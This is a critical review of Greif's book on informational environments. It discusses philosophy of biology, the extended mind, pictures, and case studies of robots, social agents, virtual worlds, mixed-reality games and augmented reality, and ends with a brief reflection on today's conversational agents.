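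Greif says that an organism misperceives an affordance when conditions in the organism or its surroundings are unusual, or when it fails to grasp what it can do with an object. Further cues may then correct the error. This is a sensible account of when errors happen, but Greif says little about what happens in a perceiver who makes one, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know.

### Fields, beavers and herds

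If perception succeeds when an organism gets right what it needs to, its success depends heavily on what counts as the organism's environment. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each organism has its own world. Greif objects that this makes it hard to explain how different organisms interact in the same place. He prefers a scheme that the philosopher Robert Brandon published in 1995.

In Brandon's scheme, an organism's external environment consists of all the physical and living conditions around it that may affect it. Its ecological environment consists of the conditions that do affect how well it reproduces. The selective environment consists of those that make genetically different members of a population reproduce at different rates. In Brandon's example, a farmer sows a field with genetically uniform seed. If the plants in one corner do badly, their poor growth shows a difference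 in the ecological environment. If she sows two varieties and the poor corner hurts one more than the other, the selective environment differs there too. If it hurts both equally, the field varies ecologically but not selectively. All these conditions are objective, although we can identify the ecological and selective ones only by looking at the plants.

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that organisms construct their environments, and that we can't describe an organism's environment without first describing what the organism does. He rejected the view that organisms evolve solutions to fixed problems in their environments. Organisms keep changing the conditions they adapt to, which may also help to explain why they never fit their surroundings perfectly.

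Lewontin's word "construct" covers very different cases. A grazing herd changes the plants and soil of its pasture. It may also overgraze the land until the soil washes away, which feeds algae downstream and ruins the herd. One subspecies of fruit fly from dry regions prefers more humidity than its relatives from wetter places. It finds that humidity by living in crevices where moisture collects, without altering them.

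Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, counted five senses of "construction" in Lewontin's work and distinguished construction from constitution. An organism constructs part of its environment when it intervenes in a physical process and changes its course, as a beaver does by building a dam. It constitutes a feature of its environment when that feature exists only because of how the organism treats things. A territory is the standard example. A tree inside it may be exactly like a tree outside it, and the border exists because the animals behave differently on either side. If they move away, the old territory ceases to exist and they set up a new one elsewhere.

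Greif insists that this does not make territories subjective, since an observer can map one by watching the animals. He adds that constitution always requires information, because a territorial animal has to register whether an intruder is inside or outside. A beaver, by contrast, can benefit from its dam without grasping what it has changed. Building does not distinguish higher animals from lower ones. Godfrey-Smith lists cockroaches, hawks and dolphins as animals that rely on constitution, and termites, beavers and humans as constructors. Many animals do both. An animal that marks its territory, for example, adds something physical to the world that changes how others treat the place.

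Greif reads Godfrey-Smith's notion of construction as excluding cases like overgrazing, in which organisms harm themselves. But the definition Greif quotes contains no such restriction, and overgrazing changes the course of a physical process. The exclusion comes from a separate decision to count only changes that have, or may acquire, an adaptive function. This suits Greif's interest in how organisms make their surroundings more useful to themselves, but an explanation of why populations collapse would have to include the harmful cases.

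### Informational environments

An organism's ecological environment consists of the conditions that matter to it, whether or not it can detect them. Greif defines its informational environment as the nearby events and objects that it can detect and that correlate with some of those conditions. These events and objects are signals of conditions that may be far away, in the past or future, or hidden from the senses. Detecting the signals must serve an adaptive function for the organism's population, and the signals must either be unequivocal or become clear enough with the help of other cues. Greif uses "adaptive" loosely, so a habit that spreads by imitation can qualify even if nobody needs it to survive.

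The two environments can easily differ. A tropical plant depends on constant warmth but never has to keep track of it. A migratory bird has to find suitable temperatures and food, so signs of them belong to its informational environment. If an animal can detect something that makes no difference to what it does, Greif counts this as noise, although it may become useful later.

Signals that organisms produce on purpose can also belong to an informational environment. Greif allows usage or definition, instead of nature, to connect these signals with their sources. This departs considerably from his strict natural regularities, because people can break a convention but not a law of nature. Greif himself says that a weather report, unlike black clouds, can be mistaken about rain.

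Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis offers a reason why some organisms need to do more with information than others. According to the thesis, the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. Cognition is worth having where important conditions vary but the organism can detect reliable signs of them. The magnetic bacterium has only one variable to follow, so its environment is too simple for cognition to be worth having. In a chaotic environment without reliable signs, learning would be useless, and an organism would do better to be tough or to reproduce quickly.

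Greif accepts most of this but thinks Godfrey-Smith defines cognition too narrowly, as problem-solving inside the individual. Much of what people do relies directly on perception, as it does in simpler animals. Godfrey-Smith also reserves the word "information" for signals with a sender and a receiver, and calls natural signs "cues". Greif thinks cues can play the same role as signals, since a natural sign can alert an animal to a predator it cannot see, just as a warning call can.

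As far as Greif knows, the philosopher Kim Sterelny was the first to speak of informational environments, in 2003. Sterelny emphasised that these environments can be hostile. Harmless prey may mimic poisonous species, and predators may look like pieces of plant. In what he calls a transparent environment, an animal can rely on one or a few simple cues. In an opaque one, no amount of cognition would help. He thinks complex cognition evolves in the translucent environments in between, where animals have to check several unreliable cues against each other.

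Greif adopts these terms but holds that deceptive signals impoverish the deceived animal's informational environment and are not genuine parts of it. When a predator looks like a piece of wood, the regularity connecting real wood with its appearance still holds, but the predator's appearance has a different cause. Greif infers that some difference must be detectable in principle. He also argues that deception cannot be the norm, because trying to get things right would be useless in a perfectly treacherous world.

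This keeps his use of "information" consistent, but a difference that is detectable only in principle does not protect the prey. It is also hard to describe the prey's problem, or to explain why its descendants might evolve sharper eyes, without mentioning the camouflage. Greif does mention it, saying that it gives the animal extra tasks and may even make its informational environment dysfunctional. So he and Sterelny differ mainly about whether to count false signals as part of the environment or as damage to it.

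Informational environments can also become richer. A difference counts as a change only if it lasts on the receiver's own timescale. An ecological change may cause it, but usually signals appear, disappear or become easier to detect while the regularities behind them stay the same. For example, a thermometer makes temperature easier to follow without changing the weather.

Greif thinks a new kind of information, with new rules connecting signals to their sources, appears very rarely. A sunrise or a newborn child brings new information only in a trivial sense. His best natural example of a new kind is the origin of life, because there was no genetic information before it. Language is harder to classify, because it gives people another way to learn about things that exist anyway, but promises and orders would not exist without it. For human beings, the typical change comes from a technology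 that alters how they find out about the conditions that matter to them without altering the conditions themselves.

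## Artefacts: pictures, robots, virtual worlds and augmented reality

Clark and Chalmers, in the 1998 paper that named active externalism, argued that some things outside the head are part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers thought that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

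Clark and Chalmers relied on the parity principle, which is that we should count a process outside the head as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive inside the head. They also required that Otto's notebook be reliably at hand, that its contents be easy to get at, and that he trust them automatically. He must also have consciously accepted the contents in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were not sure about this condition. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, a later defence of their view, explains that the boundary of a mind can move with the activity. For example, someone who is dreaming thinks with the brain alone.

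### Which links count

Greif accepts the general idea but thinks Clark and Chalmers neglect history by asking only how a person and a notebook interact now. He thinks we must know how such links came about to tell a genuine function from a lucky effect. In his version, a link between an organism and something outside it counts if it has a proper function, meaning that its past successes help explain why such links still occur. He suggests that people have evolved a general and very adaptable ability to make and use such things, rather than one specific to notebooks or smartphones.

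Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the main objection in 2001, arguing that a thing does not become part of a cognitive process just by being connected to one. Greif answers that accidental connections don't count on his account, and that a part need not have the features of the whole. Paper can be part of the process of long multiplication without being able to think. Adams and Aizawa also objected that notebooks work quite differently from brains. Greif replies, as he did to critics of AI, that only the function has to match.

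This rules out accidental connections but not reliable ones. Kim Sterelny points out that human digestion has come to depend on cooked food, yet it would be odd to say that our metabolism extends into the stove, even though cooking has the kind of history that Greif requires. *Re-Thinking the Extended Mind* (O'Regan, 2010) makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, that the usual arguments show only that some of the things that enable mental states lie outside the head, not that the mental states themselves do. We can use a link's history to establish that it has a function, but not to decide whether the artefact is part of the mind. Greif concedes that there is no firm criterion for when an artefact is integrated tightly enough to count.

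Greif has a better answer to Robert Rupert, who objected that people often lose their notebooks but carry their brains everywhere. Spiders often lose their webs too, but Greif's account requires only that the web help explain why spiders have the ability to spin.

His answer to Mark Sprevak is less convincing. Sprevak imagined Martians with minds like ours but very different insides, and asked what would follow if their links to their surroundings were too unreliable to meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Greif says such creatures would be unlikely to survive long enough to reproduce. In the article version, he adds that real populations are a better guide to cognitive functions than possible worlds. But Sprevak wanted to know whether we should credit these Martians with minds if they existed, and that question remains open even if they probably don't exist.

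### Help that changes the task

Clark and Chalmers's examples suggest that a device outside the head could simply replace something inside it. Greif thinks this almost never happens, because working out a sum in one's head and using a pocket calculator require different mental operations. He distinguishes two senses in which outside things can be "constitutive", both different from Godfrey-Smith's. Some chimpanzee populations use tools for a task that others in similar habitats do without them. The tools are weakly constitutive, since they change how the chimpanzees do the task. A beaver can get a deep pond only by building a dam, so the dam is strongly constitutive. Most gadgets are weakly constitutive, including computers that speed up what everyone could already do, enhancements that only some people can get, and devices that make up for a lost sense by using another.

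Language is Greif's best candidate for something strongly constitutive of human thought. He follows Terrence Deacon, who argued in 1997 that language and the human brain evolved together and that neither could work without the other. Greif admits that the evidence for a similar account of tools is somewhat better, because early tools have survived and early speech has not. Even that account is contested.

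Language also lets people think about things far from their present surroundings. Judging by our evolutionary relatives, Greif believes that without language we would be tied more closely to whatever was in front of us, not more shut up inside our heads, as Clark and Chalmers had suggested. So he prefers to say that the mind extends *over* the environment, not *into* it, since it was never a self-contained thing that later reached out.

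### How a picture guides action

Pictures are Greif's main example of a simple cognitive artefact. He takes from Gibson the idea that a picture is a partial record of what someone could have seen. A photograph of a valley preserves some of the invariants in the light that reached the camera and shows them inside a frame in another place, such as in a book on a table.

A picture can guide viewers only if it preserves the information they need. They must also be able to fill in what is missing and know how the view in the picture relates to the view from where the camera stood. This is fairly easy with a holiday photograph but much harder with a computer image of the core of a hydrogen bomb, because nobody has ever had the original view and only a viewer who knows nuclear physics will notice which change matters. Captions and legends help, and Greif points out that explaining one picture with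 another would be very hard.

Ruth Millikan thinks that a viewer who knows how the two views are related directly sees the valley itself through the photograph. Greif agrees that looking at pictures can become direct with practice, even if learning to do so took concepts and instruction. This may describe a skilled viewer's experience well, but it doesn't show that the viewer has stopped making inferences, since people also make practised inferences quickly and without noticing.

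Pictures of things that don't exist raise another problem. Greif's example is a herd of unicorns on a hill under two setting suns. We recognise the scene because it is like horses on a hill at sunset, and he says the picture preserves some of the information that would have been present if the scene existed. But natural information is a relation between two states of affairs, and here the depicted one doesn't exist.

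### Convergence and isomorphism

Greif handles such cases by distinguishing two ways in which artefacts inform people. Information from an artefact is convergent if it follows the same conditions in the world that a person is trying to follow, or could follow, by natural signs. When those conditions change, the artefact's signal and the natural signs must change in corresponding ways. Suppose a device detects heat and a person judges by brightness. The two agree for a source like the sun. But an LED shines brightly without getting very warm, and iron gets hot well before it glows, so the device converges with human sight only for some objects.

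A satellite navigation device converges with what a traveller could learn from a map or landmarks. Greif uses it to show that even a convergent artefact changes how people travel, as well as making travel more convenient. People use different cues, set off for unfamiliar places without preparing, and find mistakes harder to notice because they can't follow the device's calculations. Greif offers no measurements of these effects.

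A Geiger counter also qualifies as convergent, although no known animal can sense nuclear radiation, because Greif requires only that someone could hypothetically observe the natural signal. Almost any accurate instrument would meet this condition, so "convergent" comes close to meaning "accurate".

Information is isomorphic if relations inside an artificial world match the general pattern of relations in the real one. In a flight simulator, pushing a lever too far sends the simulated aeroplane into a dive. A simulated thunderstorm need not correspond to any actual storm or model the physics of storms, as long as it looks and behaves as storms do for pilots. A simulated lever must also seem within reach to the people who could reach a real one, because reach depends on the body. The match is often incomplete. Users see themselves moving but feel that they are sitting still, and some feel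 sick.

This distinction is more useful than the usual one between real and virtual. A virtual arrow projected onto a road can be convergent if it points to a real turning, whereas the unicorns can at most be isomorphic.

### Five technologies

In chapter 9 Greif applies these ideas to systems that existed by 2017, some of them much older. He relies on published work, one set of observations of people playing a game, and interviews with nine computer scientists, engineers and ergonomists in Munich. He calls the examples illustrative and expects them to look dated within a few years.

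**Evolutionary and cognitive robotics.** In 1994 Inman Harvey and colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved control programs for simple robots. The robots' sensors could tell straight edges from slanting ones but could not recognise shapes. The researchers rewarded robots for approaching triangles and avoiding rectangles, varied the programs at random, and copied the successful ones into the next generation. From some angles a rectangle affected the sensors exactly as a triangle did, and the winning programs made the robot turn slightly to look from another angle. Greif concludes that the difference between the shapes was the only variable in the robots' informational environment, and that they kept track of it without any concept of a triangle. This is his clearest case because selection, not a programmer, linked the signal to the response, although the researchers decided what to reward.

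Gordon Cheng's group in Munich models its humanoid robots on the human body. The robots have cameras, touch-sensitive skin and sensors for their own movement, and they combine the signals in a map of the body. When the researchers copied one robot's map to a similar robot, the second robot adapted it within a day. Greif thinks such robots follow some of the same information that people do. But people need that information to live, whereas the robots' designers only assume that it matters.

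**Embodied conversational agents and social robots.** The on-screen agents Greif describes read typed questions on a few set topics and answered aloud, with gestures and facial expressions. Kismet, a robot head built at MIT, responded to people's faces and tone of voice but could not understand their words. Visitors talked to it as they would to a small child, though with less respect. When one asked in a scolding tone, "Where did you put your body?", Kismet responded with what looked like embarrassment. Users also teased the on-screen agents on first meeting, which would be rude between people. Greif concludes that people treated these machines neither quite as persons nor quite as things, because signs that used to indicate a human being now came from something else. Kismet's expressions were partly isomorphic with human ones, but they would have been convergent only if the robot had something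 that worked as embarrassment does in people.

Second Life is a virtual world that opened in 2003. Its users, called residents, move around as figures of their own design and have built nearly everything in it. They can chat, but most of the cues people get from faces and voices are missing, and anyone can fake the rest. Residents therefore argue about what the remaining cues mean. For example, they disagree about whether a women-only club is for female figures or for female players. Some residents want only a loose likeness to real life, while others expect a figure to match the person behind it. Greif describes this as a disagreement about whether the information should be isomorphic or convergent. He concludes that residents have to keep negotiating what counts as information there, and that nothing within Second Life can settle this.

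**Mixed reality games.** GeoBashing was a prototype phone game that turned ordinary places into a playing field. Players raced to sets of coordinates or challenged each other to fights, which the phone decided at random, and they had to run to escape. Greif and two colleagues watched groups of 12 to 15 students try it at the University of Klagenfurt in late 2010 and early 2011. Some ran off alone at once, some worked together, and those used to online role-playing games mostly looked for a fight. When a garbage truck drove in, the players treated it as another obstacle. A patch of ice behind a building could become a target without changing physically. Greif calls such games perhaps the clearest case of a transformed informational environment. Pokémon Go, which became hugely popular in 2016, added creatures that appear on players' screens as if standing in the street. The company behind the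 game had to remove game items from places such as cemeteries and Holocaust memorials, where people found the game offensive.

**Augmented reality** systems add computer-generated elements to what a person sees, in real time. Sixth Sense, a prototype from MIT, combined a small camera and projector that the user wore on the chest. It could recognise a book and project reviews onto its cover, or turn a wall into a telephone keypad. The Driver Focus Vehicle, presented in 2013, monitored both the road and the driver's face. If the driver was looking away from a danger, a strip of lights around the cabin drew attention to it. Greif concludes that the added information does not have to be about anything nearby, but that the system and its user must pick up the same cues about what the user is doing.

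Greif also discusses the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in May 2016. The car's sensors failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver did not brake. A separate system checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but it was not connected to the one that monitored the road. Greif describes the crash as a failure of convergence. The term adds little to the fact that the car failed to detect the trailer, but it draws attention to the missing connection between the two systems.

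### Naturalising the artificial

Greif thinks that in all these cases, artefacts change people's informational environments, and people have to fit the changes into what they already expect of things and of each other. He calls this "naturalising" the artificial, partly by analogy with a plant that settles in a new region or an immigrant who becomes a citizen. People may learn new cues, reinterpret old ones, or make new rules. If both humans and machines give human-like signals, for instance, such a signal indicates only that one or the other is present, and people need further cues to tell which. Mobile phones became partly acceptable in public as people worked out when to use them, and Greif expects the same to happen with mobile games.

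The cases support the first half of this account much better than the second, because they show people confused, amused or annoyed by new artefacts but rarely show anyone getting used to them. The students tried GeoBashing in short trials, the visitors met Kismet in a laboratory, and the residents of Second Life had not settled their disputes. Only the Sussex robots clearly reached a stable new way of responding, and they did so by selection over generations rather than by learning as people do. This matters because Greif counts a change in an informational environment only if it lasts.

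People may have teased the agents because they knew that these were machines, and not because the boundary had become unclear. Testing Greif's idea would require following the same users for months and recording which cues they relied on, before and after. Such a study could examine, for example, whether drivers with satellite navigation stop noticing landmarks. Greif's brief inquiries suggest what to look for, which is a reasonable aim for a philosopher, but they can't show how often naturalisation happens or how long it takes.

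### What computers do to people

Greif intends all this to support one of the book's boldest claims, that the most notable effect of computers on human cognition is that they change how people perceive, think and act, rather than that they might think. In the funder's record of the book, Greif (2017) writes more cautiously of the "most notable potential effect" of intelligent environments.

The cases make it plausible that computers have this effect, but "most notable" is a comparison, and Greif never weighs the alternatives. The effect is also not unique to computers, since he grants that the mechanical clock was a cognitive artefact that changed how people experienced time and organised their work. He sees differences in kind as well as the difference in degree that Pokropski questioned, because some computers interpret what their users do and adapt to it, and others mix simulated things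 with real ones.

Conversational agents have changed a lot since Greif wrote the book. In 2026 they talk fluently about almost any subject, in speech and writing, and they can write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of millions of people use them.

This undermines the contrast in Greif's claim. In 2017 he could contrast a speculative question about machines with a visible effect on people, but much of that effect now comes from what the machines can do. Someone who asks an agent to plan a trip or find the flaw in an argument goes about thinking differently because the agent is good at tasks that used to require human thought. The more capable agents become, the less sense it makes to treat their abilities and their influence on people as rival explanations of why computers matter.

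Greif is still right that the influence doesn't depend on whether machines really think. Nobody believes that a navigation device thinks, yet it changes how people find their way. His remark about human-like signals also still holds. Fluent writing used to be a nearly certain sign of a human author, much as the tracks in the wood were a sign of quail until the pheasants arrived. The writing may look the same as before, but readers who care who wrote it now need another sign.
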